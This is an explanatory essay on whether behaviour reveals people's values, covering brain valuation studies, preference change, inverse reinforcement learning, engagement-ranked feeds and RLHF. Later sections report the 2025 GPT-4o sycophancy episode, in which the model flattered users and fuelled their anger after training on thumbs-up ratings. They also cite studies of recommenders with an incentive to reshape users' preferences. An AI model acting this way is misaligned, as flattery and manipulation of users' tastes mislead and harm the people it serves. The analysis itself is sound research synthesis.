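In a 2009 study by Maël Lebreton and colleagues, people in a brain scanner looked at pictures of faces, houses and paintings. They rated how pleasant some were and judged the age of others. After leaving the scanner, they said which pictures they preferred. Activity in several brain regions, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low down behind the forehead, rose and fell with how much people liked a picture, even when they were judging age. Lebreton and colleagues concluded that the brain has an automatic valuation system, which works whether or not anyone asks for a valuation.

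If they are right, people register how much they like something without making a choice about it. This fits the claim that ranking doesn't require choosing. The people in the scanner may still have had desires, since a pleasant picture might prompt a faint wish to keep looking at it. The regions also included the ventral striatum, part of the system that Berridge and Robinson connect with "wanting". A scan can show that a signal varies with liking but not, on its own, whether the signal *is* a liking, a desire or something else that goes with them.

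Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv went much further in a 2021 paper, arguing that the brain may not compute values on a single scale. An animal could choose by comparing options feature by feature, or by learning directly which action to take in which situation, without giving any option a number. Things that people like also tend to hold their attention and prepare them to act, so a brain signal that varies with value may reflect attention or preparation for action instead. If Hayden and Niv are right, a utility function can still describe someone's choices, but we shouldn't expect her brain to compute it.

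Even researchers who accept such signals disagree about what they represent. *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that researchers have confused the pleasantness of an experience with the abstract value the brain uses to compare options. Part of its evidence is that most brain responses associated with how pleasant or unpleasant a taste is differ from those for sights. The more general signals overlap with those that appear when people weigh very different kinds of options against each other. On this view, Lebreton's general signal would be closer to a preference than to a feeling, even though it appeared when people weren't making choices.

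### Does choosing change what people like?

If people partly construct their preferences, choosing something might make them like it more. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate several items, choose between two they had rated about equally, and rate them all again. They tended to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists have usually explained this with *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding thoughts that clash. Someone who has just turned down a good toaster can relieve the discomfort by deciding it wasn't so good.

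More than fifty years later, Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that Brehm's design would produce this result even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are slightly unreliable, and a choice gives more information about what a person liked all along. Suppose Beth ranks Rocky Road ice cream seventh and chocolate chip ninth, but then chooses chocolate chip. She probably liked chocolate chip more than her first ranking suggested, so we should expect it to move up when she ranks the flavours again, whether or not choosing it changed how much she liked it.

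Chen and Risen found the same problem in a study of monkeys and children. Suppose a monkey picks apple over banana, and then chooses between banana and cherry. Only three rankings put apple above banana: apple-banana-cherry, apple-cherry-banana and cherry-apple-banana. Cherry beats banana in two of the three. So if all the rankings were equally likely to begin with, about two thirds of the monkeys should pick cherry even if their tastes never changed. Their choices could still seem to show that they liked banana less after rejecting it.

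To separate the two explanations, Chen and Risen asked 80 people to rank 15 art prints twice. Half of them chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth before the second ranking, and the other half chose after it. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 in the second, even though the second group had not yet chosen. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. In a second experiment with 100 people, who expected to receive the print they chose, the figures were 1.94 and 0.94. This difference was marginally significant (p = 0.06), so choosing may have had some effect of its own.

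Alós-Ferrer and Shi's *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* showed that Chen and Risen's general mathematical proof is incorrect as stated. But the experiments don't depend on the proof, and researchers began to correct for the problem. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman's *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (2021) combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants in total. It found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no sign that selective publication explained it. The effect therefore seems to be real, although Chen and Risen were right that the older studies couldn't establish it.

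The cause of this effect is less clear. Sharot (2010) told people that they were choosing subliminally between holiday destinations, but a computer had picked at random. People in studies of this kind typically rate the "chosen" option higher afterwards, so believing that one has chosen something may be enough. Alós-Ferrer and Granic found no such effect with real money. They first had people choose between an original bet and an alternative, which was randomly set to be plainly worse or plainly better so that people would take the original bet or reject it. People then made eight choices between original bets and new ones. Those who had earlier taken the original bets chose them 6.05 times out of eight on average, and those who had rejected them chose them 6.02 times. This analysis covered 586 people and excluded anyone who had picked a plainly worse bet.

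Both results could hold if a choice changes preferences only when it is difficult, since turning down a worse bet leaves nothing to regret. Or people may revise their view of a holiday more easily than their view of a bet with stated odds and prizes. Cognitive dissonance might explain why only difficult choices change preferences, but *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* has cast doubt on another standard dissonance experiment, in which people write essays against their own opinions. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports that choices shaped preferences in 189 infants too young to talk, so if dissonance is the cause, it can't require much reflection.

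Choosing can also hide a preference without changing it. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* describes Norma, who would like someone else to give her all of a sum of money but splits it equally whenever the decision is hers. If we let her choose between splitting the money herself and having a third party give her everything, she feels responsible for that decision too and splits it, so her choices never reveal that she would prefer to be given it all.

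The cellist's evenings may involve both problems. Choosing videos on a night when she could easily have practised may make her like them slightly more. If so, her later ratings partly reflect her earlier choices and aren't independent evidence of what she originally liked. The corrected studies suggest this is possible, but they mostly tested single choices in a laboratory, and nobody knows whether the effect would build up over 80 evenings.

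## How much do a person's choices reveal about her values?

Norma splits the money whenever the decision is hers, but she would prefer someone else to give her all of it. Anyone who inferred her preference only from her choices would get it wrong. The economist Amartya Sen objected to this sort of inference in 1973 and again in *Rational Fools* (1977). He argued that if we define a person's preference as whatever she chooses, and her utility as a number that represents this preference, then anyone who chooses consistently, whether an egoist or a "raving altruist", will seem to be maximising her own utility.

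Sen thought this approach presumes too little, because there are other sources of information about preferences and welfare besides choices, and too much, because a choice may be a compromise among many considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare may be only one. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his example. If hearing about torture makes you sick, your concern is *sympathy*. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is *commitment*.

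Suppose Ines, Joan and Kim each give £50 to a campaign against torture. Ines can't sleep for thinking about the victims, and feels better once she has paid. Joan sleeps well but thinks torture is wrong. Kim wants to impress the colleague who is collecting the money. Joan's donation is a problem for economists who use choices to measure welfare, since she is £50 poorer and no happier, but it is a good guide to her values. Someone studying values has more trouble with Kim, because her donation looks exactly like Joan's.

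Sen concluded that a single ranking can't describe a person who acts from commitment. In *Rational Fools*, he proposed adding *metarankings*, or rankings of rankings. Joan might have one ranking that reflects her interests and another that reflects her principles, and think it better to act on her principles. A metaranking is close to Frankfurt's second-order desire, and Joan's bank statement doesn't show hers.

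Even testing whether someone's choices are consistent is hard. Sen pointed out that people like variety, so a single choice may be the wrong thing to look at. But in a longer sequence of choices, we can't easily tell inconsistency from a change of taste. The cellist's evenings could show inconsistency, a change of taste, or neither.

Choices also depend on beliefs, as with the man who mistook wasabi for avocado. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) argued that economists should abandon revealed preference, because the notion is unclear and they have no good reason to avoid talking about subjective states. Beck points out that standard models of consumer choice avoid the problem of mistaken beliefs by assuming that shoppers know everything relevant about the goods. Beliefs can't be fully inferred from behaviour either, since behaviour only partly determines what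 model of the world an agent has, according to *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025).

Berneman goes further in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* and argues that choices wouldn't reveal preferences even if we knew the person's beliefs, because beliefs and preferences aren't enough to produce a choice. The cellist may be an example, since she knows exactly what an evening of videos is like.

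An observer must also decide what the options were. Beck discusses the philosopher Johanna Thoma's example of a woman who drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. Her choices are consistent if her options were "coffee on a relaxed day" and "tea before a meeting". Similarly, the cellist might prefer the cello when rested and videos when tired. But descriptions this detailed could make almost any record of choices consistent.

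### Working backwards from behaviour

Engineers face the same difficulties when they use algorithms to infer what people want. In ordinary *reinforcement learning*, they give a system a reward function, and it learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. This works well for chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. It is much less clear what reward function would train a robot to scramble an egg. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem by starting from behaviour they assumed to be optimal and asking which reward function it was optimal for.

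Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the framework that these engineers share with many economists. It has five parts:

- the states a person can be in, such as being in or out of practice
- the actions open to her in each state
- the probability that an action takes her from one state to another
- a reward for each action in each state
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

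A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each state, and the best policy earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards. In the simplest inverse problem, the observer knows the policy and everything in the list except the rewards.

Ng and Russell worked out the set of all reward functions that would make a given policy optimal. This set always includes useless ones, such as the function that gives every action zero reward, which makes every policy optimal. Early methods looked for the reward function under which the person's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero function, but only because the engineer has decided to prefer wide margins.

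Less trivial reward functions can also fit equally well. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and we start with any reward function that explains the cellist's behaviour. We add 9 points on the evening she becomes a good player, and subtract 1 point on every later evening she stays one. If she stays good forever, the subtractions after discounting are 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which add up to 9 and cancel the bonus. If she lets her playing slip, we subtract 10 points on the evening she stops being good, and the total is again zero. So the change gives her no reason to do anything differently. But under the new reward function becoming a good player is valuable in itself, while under the original it may matter only for what it leads to.

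This is an example of *potential shaping*. According to a theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no amount of behaviour observed in a given environment can distinguish between reward functions that differ only in this way. Watching the person in environments that work differently can help, since additions to the reward that cancel out in one environment may not cancel out in another.

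Inverse reinforcement learning can be useful even so. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers applied it to 110 million trips in Google Maps, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. They believe it is the largest published application in a real setting. But people choosing a route mostly want to get somewhere quickly and safely, and few wish their preferences were different.

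### What the 80 evenings settle

Because people rarely follow an optimal policy exactly, most researchers now use the Boltzmann model. For the cellist's 80–20 split, it gave

β(U_videos − U_cello) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

The evenings settle this product and nothing else. We can also add a habit term, h, for whatever draws her to her phone regardless of how good the videos are. The equation becomes β(U_videos − U_cello) + h = 1.39, and every row of this table predicts the same 80–20 split:

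| β (how reliably she picks the better option) | h (habit favouring videos) | U_videos − U_cello |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.77 |
| −1 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.39 | −1 |

Changing β from 1 to 0.5 is harmless because it only changes the units. If β is −1, however, the cello is better than videos by 1.39, and the cellist tends to pick the worse option. Researchers exclude this possibility by requiring β to be zero or higher, which is a sensible assumption, but one they didn't learn from observing her evenings. Observing another thousand evenings would give them a more precise estimate of how often she watches videos, but no more information about β. If the model also includes a term for habit, they can't tell which activity she prefers even when β is positive.

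Suppose that, as an experiment, she starts leaving her phone in a drawer upstairs, and now watches videos on only 40 evenings in 100. The log of the odds that she watches falls from 1.39 to −0.41, a difference of about 1.79. We could conclude that the sight of the phone had been adding 1.79 to the pull of the videos, or that she dislikes going upstairs and fetching the phone makes an evening of videos worse by the same amount. We can't decide between these explanations from the experiment alone, because we also need to assume something about what moving the phone can change.

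Economists and AI researchers tend to interpret the randomness in the model differently. Rawat and Rust explain that economists get the same formula by supposing that people always choose what is best for them, given circumstances that the observer can't see. On this interpretation, the cello was the better option for her on those 20 evenings. AI researchers more often treat the randomness as error. If it is error and videos are always better, she practised by mistake.

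People who make no errors reveal less about their values than people who make some. If the cellist had watched videos every night, we could infer that she preferred them but not by how much. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, 2026) prove a similar result about people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film-goer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. They first assume only that her average loss, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then identify the best option well enough by copying her latest choice. But no method is guaranteed to reveal how good the other options are, because she may stop choosing them before the observer has much evidence about them.

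The observer can do better if the learner follows the Boltzmann model and her estimates of the rewards approach the true ones. He can then work back from how often she chooses each option to how rewarding it is, but only if he knows β and the sum of all the rewards. With β at 1 and a sum of zero, the cellist's split gives 0.69 for videos and −0.69 for the cello. With β at −1, the same calculation would swap the two numbers.

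### Any reward function will fit

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem in the table is general. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns what she wants into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality, biases and bad habits. If π is her policy, then p(R) = π. They generously assume that the observer already knows π and so can predict everything she does.

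Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. So a complete record of someone's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

Three such pairs are especially simple:

- She wants nothing, since R is zero everywhere, and her planner produces π regardless.
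- She is perfectly rational, and her reward function gives 1 point for doing whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else.
- She is perfectly *anti*-rational. Her reward function gives −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner always picks the lowest score.

A machine that chose the wrong pair could do a lot of damage. A policy's *regret* is how far it falls short of the best policy. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that, whatever policy a machine follows, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function. Since the person's behaviour rules out no reward function, it can't rule out that one.

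When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. No pair can be much simpler than the policy, because a program that describes the pair can produce the policy with one more short step, applying p to R. A program that describes the policy can produce any of the three pairs above with only a few more lines, so all three are close to the simplest possible.

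Simplicity doesn't help to tell a reward function from its opposite, either. If we reverse every reward in the true reward function, and have the true planner reverse them back before using them, the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer. But according to the new reward function, the person wants to avoid everything she actually wants.

These results depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language that describes the true pair in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which basic steps such as putting a minus sign in front of a function are short. They also conjecture, without proving it, that the true pair is *more* complex than the useless ones, because it has to contain every detail of a person's biases. Simplicity would then count against the true pair. In one experiment, for example, digits from people's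 social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce this pattern. The conjecture is plausible, but the case against relying on simplicity is strong without it, because the reversed pair is about as simple as the true one.

If we ask the cellist and she says that the cello matters more to her, her answer is also part of her policy, which covers everything she does. The theorem therefore allows for a planner that makes her say the opposite of what she wants. To use her answer as evidence, we have to assume that she is usually sincere and knows her own mind.

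To choose between the pairs, we need assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. We might assume, for example, that the cellist is more likely to pick a better option than a worse one, or that a choice she regrets the next morning was probably a mistake. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share such assumptions and did not get them from observation alone.

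Armstrong and Mindermann don't fully explain where the assumptions come from, but culture seems to be part of the answer. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People in the same culture also disagree about which choices are rational, and one person may change her mind when someone argues with her. Armstrong and Mindermann object to evolution as another source. They argue that our biases would have been efficient in our ancestors' environment only if human goals were roughly the same as what evolution selects for, and they aren't.

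Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result with Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is a little misleading, because what the cellist values is a fact about her, even if it is hard to establish. The theorem shows that her behaviour doesn't settle this fact. It doesn't cover evidence about how her brain produces the behaviour, though someone would still have to decide which brain signals represent what she wants. And on a surface account of valuing, there may be no hidden reward function to find.

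### Modelling people's mistakes

In 2015, before this theorem, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman tried to deal with irrationality by describing particular biases. They showed that the Boltzmann model goes wrong when people make the same mistake repeatedly, because it treats errors as random. They instead inferred a person's preferences together with her biases, including *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give too much weight to imminent rewards.

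This could explain the cellist. Suppose videos are worth 5 to her as soon as she starts, the cello is worth 8 but only after an hour of tedious exercises, and she divides each reward by one plus the number of hours until she gets it. At noon, watching videos at seven is worth 5/8, or about 0.63, and the reward of practising, which would come at eight, is worth 8/9, or about 0.89, so she plans to practise. At seven, the videos are worth 5/1 = 5 and the cello 8/2 = 4, so she picks up her phone. A model that includes this bias can predict 80 evenings of videos and still assign the cello a higher value for her.

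Such a model works only if it contains the right biases, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask what happens if researchers leave out an important one. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by having the system learn the biases too. Armstrong and Mindermann, who call this a promising first try, say the method starts with a planner close to the Boltzmann model and adjusts it to fit someone who is systematically irrational. But starting close to rationality is a normative assumption, and without some assumption of this kind the system could just as well learn that the person always does the opposite of what she wants.

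More recent papers examine how much harm a wrong model does. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications, and works out which errors each can tolerate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when a person doesn't decide the way the model assumes, the method still yields a well-defined reward function, but it may not be hers. If the cellist acts from habit and the model leaves habit out, the figure of 1.39 will look just as precise as if the model were correct.

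### The search for purified preferences

Behavioural economists have a similar problem when they try to purify people's inconsistent preferences. They treat some choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen if she hadn't made those mistakes. In practice, this often means what she would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

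It is sometimes easy to tell that a choice was a mistake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give the example of energy companies that sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs. A customer who picks a more expensive tariff has surely made a mistake, because we can rank the tariffs by price without knowing anything about her psychology.

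Their other examples have no such independent ranking. In one experiment, students given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. It seems irrational for the wording to matter so much, but that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In another experiment, workers choosing a snack to receive a week later were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier. The cellist's plan at noon and her choice at seven differ in much the same way, and we can't assume that the earlier decision is the true one just because it is calmer or healthier.

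Infante and colleagues object that nobody describes how the inner rational agent thinks. Economists explain the psychological shell in detail, including its limited attention and its dislike of losses, but they assume that the agent inside is rational. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, replies that purification doesn't need an inner agent if we distinguish *procedural* rationality (roughly, reasoning well) from *structural* rationality (roughly, having attitudes that fit together). An economist can then ask which preferences would fit together, without supposing that some part of the person already has them.

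Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, accepts something like this but sees a deeper problem. In her example, you are choosing between two flats at the same rent. One is small and tasteful with a short commute, and the other is large and tacky but close to nature. You choose the small flat after a dreadful journey home, and the large one after seeing beautiful pictures of the countryside in the estate agent's office, though you think neither circumstance should matter. Perhaps rationality requires you to settle on one ranking, but it may not tell you which one, and your desires may be too vague to decide it. Even if people ought to have precise preferences, Thoma calls it a fallacy to infer that there is already a precise answer about what is good for them. An economist who wants a complete ranking anyway could fill the gaps on objective grounds, but could then no longer claim to rely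 only on people's own views.

This worry differs from Armstrong and Mindermann's. If the cellist values the cello more but habit hides it, there is a right answer that her choices alone can't reveal. But she may never have settled how many restful evenings she would give up to play a Bach suite well. If she hasn't, an economist who gives an exact figure has made that decision for her.

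## What happens when AI systems are trained on what people click or rate highly?

Software that chooses posts or videos, called a *recommender*, has to give every item an exact score, even if its users haven't settled what they want. Most large recommenders rank items mainly by *engagement*. They predict how likely a user is to click, reply, share or keep watching, and put the items with the highest predictions first. By this measure, each of the cellist's 80 evenings of videos was a success. Companies that make chatbots rely more on ratings from paid raters and from users who press a thumbs-up button.

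### Crisps and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a platform that only wants to make its users happy but judges their happiness by how long they stay. The example leaves out the profit motive that critics often blame for engagement ranking, since longer sessions sell more advertising. The paper compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

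In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The reflective self gets to decide only when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. It also decides whether to open the app at all, and it predicts correctly, on average, what a session will be like. Four numbers describe the session:

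- v, the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested
- W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing
- q, the probability after each item that the reflective self is still interested
- p, the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness"

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs her W. So if she opens the app:

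expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, she doesn't open it. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1:

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.9 | 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
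| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The last two rows have the same session length, so a platform that observes only session length can't tell them apart. If p rises above 10/11, she stops opening the app. So if a platform kept making its content more moreish, engagement would climb steadily and then suddenly drop to zero, as it does when someone who constantly used an app deletes it.

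Some moreishness can be good for her in this model. Suppose the more moreish items are also a little better for her, so that v = 2 + 0.4p. Her benefit then peaks at 11, when p is 0.5. Her sessions are longest when p is about 0.93, where her benefit is again zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, which is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say we can't avoid. The assumption suits a user who regrets her evening better than one who needed a rest and feels guilty about it. The model also implies that nobody does worse on average by opening the app than by staying away, because the reflective self predicts correctly. Yet Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which some people seemed happier after researchers induced them to give up social media. Those people may have misjudged how the app was affecting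 them.

### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether engagement and stated preferences diverge on a real platform. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then read the tweets from both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

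The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17). Users were slightly more likely to say they wanted the algorithm's tweets overall (0.06), but less likely to want the political tweets it chose (−0.18). Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. Engagement therefore seems to be a tolerable guide to what these users said they wanted in general, but a poor guide to which political tweets they said they wanted.

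People can want to see a tweet without valuing what it expresses. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked at values more directly in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They compared what 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) said they valued with the values expressed in posts, using a standard list of 19 values that includes caring and tradition. They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are the same and −1 if one reverses the other.

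People's values matched the posts from accounts they followed moderately well, at 0.30. The figure for the values that the algorithm amplified was −0.15 overall, with −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, the Republicans' figure was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suspect replies are the cause. The posts that people liked or reposted tended to fit their values, but the posts that Democrats replied to tended slightly against theirs (−0.07), perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's algorithm can weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If this is right, the algorithm responds to people's objections by showing them more of the same. The evidence is thin, since the data on individual engagement covered just 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say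 the mechanism still needs a causal test.

### Experiments with other feeds

Two field experiments replaced people's social media feeds during the 2024 American election season. One, described in Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), followed 2,000 users of Bluesky, a platform that lets outsiders build their own feeds, for eight weeks. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned people to an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, or a feed that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based one increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. After the election, people with the less toxic feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based one.

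Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, got less clear-cut results from a larger study. They used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Their five alternative feeds promoted content such as constructive comments, reliable news and posts likely to appeal to supporters of both political parties. Together, the feeds slightly reduced hostility between the two groups, by 0.027 standard deviations. People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook but 19 seconds more on X, so X's own ranking apparently wasn't even maximising the time they spent there.

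The alternative feeds also slightly worsened people's reported experience of the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline came mostly from two feeds, one that added news and another that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. These feeds may have been better for public life without being what users wanted. A platform that stops maximising engagement still has to choose another goal, and users' enjoyment is only one option.

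### From picks to a score

In RLHF, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Engineers use these picks to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. To get from picks to scores, they usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, then:

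P(a rater picks A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

This is the Boltzmann model with β set at 1. If 75 of 100 raters pick A, the odds are 3 to 1, so A's score should be higher than B's by ln 3, or about 1.10. If raters also prefer B to a third answer, C, by 75 to 25, the model puts A 2.20 above C and predicts that 90 of 100 would pick A over C. Engineers can't ask 100 people about every pair, so they train the reward model on many comparisons, adjusting it until the picks people made are as probable as possible.

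Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a question about caring for a parent with dementia. One answer includes a joke about forgetfulness. Sixty raters pick it because it is a bit livelier, while the other 40 pick the plain answer because they think it is wrong to laugh at someone who is ill. The joking answer's score is then higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. This difference depends only on how many raters picked each answer, so a moral objection counts as much as a mild taste for jokes.

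*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) makes this criticism of RLHF in general, and adds that choosing between two answers doesn't let raters separate what they would like for themselves from what they think would be good for the public. The choice also doesn't show whether a rater acted from what Sen calls sympathy or from what he calls commitment. A company could ask raters how strongly they prefer an answer, but a strong preference doesn't necessarily reflect a person's values, since people can also feel strongly about formatting such as bullet points.

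### Do people rate flattery highly?

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version was too *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

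OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Some testers had noticed that the model seemed slightly off, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI launched it because users had rated it well in A/B tests, which compare versions of a product by giving them to different users. This is a company's account of its own mistake, not a controlled experiment, but it shows high ratings and bad behaviour occurring together in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

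Controlled studies support the same conclusion. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot made people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

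Steve Rathje and colleagues, also in 2025, had people discuss politics with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and held more extreme and more confident views after talking to them. They also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones biased. So a rater who sincerely tries to reward impartiality may reward agreement instead.

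### What people ask for

Few people say they want flattery from AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries who had described in a few sentences how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. Helpfulness and friendliness, which they counted together, came next at 23%, followed by usefulness and politeness at 22% each. 18% objected to AI that is biased or tries to influence people's opinions.

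People agreed that AI should be truthful, but they meant somewhat different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, others wanted to hear all sides and make up their own minds, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought political correctness was suppressing. People disagreed more openly about whether AI should seem human. Of the 15% who mentioned this, 57% wanted it and 33% didn't. Many requests also came with conditions, such as "unless otherwise asked", which people can't express by choosing between two answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI similarly conceded that no single default personality could suit everyone who used ChatGPT.

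These answers were short and show what came to mind first. Classifying them took judgement, and two people who did this independently agreed only moderately. Nobody asked for forgiveness or inner harmony, though surely some of the 1,500 value them, so the list shows what people want *from AI*, not everything they value. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also suggest that chatbots' persistent factual errors are evidence that current training fails to identify what people want. That inference seems weak, because a company can know that people want accurate answers and still find them hard to produce.

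### Systems that change what people want

A feed can also change its users' tastes and opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) had 4,965 American X users spend about seven weeks in 2023 on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and had no significant effect on well-being. It also shifted their policy priorities in a conservative direction by 0.11 standard deviations. By the end, 11.7% of those who switched followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

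Switching the algorithm *off* had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues say this is partly because the algorithm leads people to new accounts, which they keep following after they leave the algorithmic feed. This complicates the Twitter audit, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge, because over time the algorithm helps determine whom users "choose" to follow. The effects were modest, though, and the algorithm didn't detectably change which party people supported or how hostile they were to the other one.

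Micah Carroll and colleagues formalized the general problem in 2024. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward function stays the same whatever the system does. They instead let the person's reward function change over time, and let the system's actions influence how it changes. It is then hard to say which version of the person's preferences the system should satisfy.

Suppose the cellist now rates an evening of music lessons at 6 and an evening of celebrity gossip at 3, but after ten evenings of gossip she would rate it at 9. Over 100 evenings, the lessons would score 600, while the gossip would score 10 × 3 + 90 × 9 = 840. A system that maximises her total ratings would therefore change her tastes. We could instead tell the system to use her present ratings, which give 100 evenings of gossip a score of only 300. But this rule would also stop it from introducing her to late Beethoven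 quartets, even if she would find them dull for ten evenings and love them for the next ninety.

A system that looks only one evening ahead would choose the lessons, because 6 is more than 3. Carroll and colleagues found that planning less far ahead can partly reduce a system's incentive to influence people in ways they wouldn't want. But a shortsighted system can still change people's tastes by accident, and may be more likely to offer whatever pleases them immediately. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what such a system should aim for, and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious.

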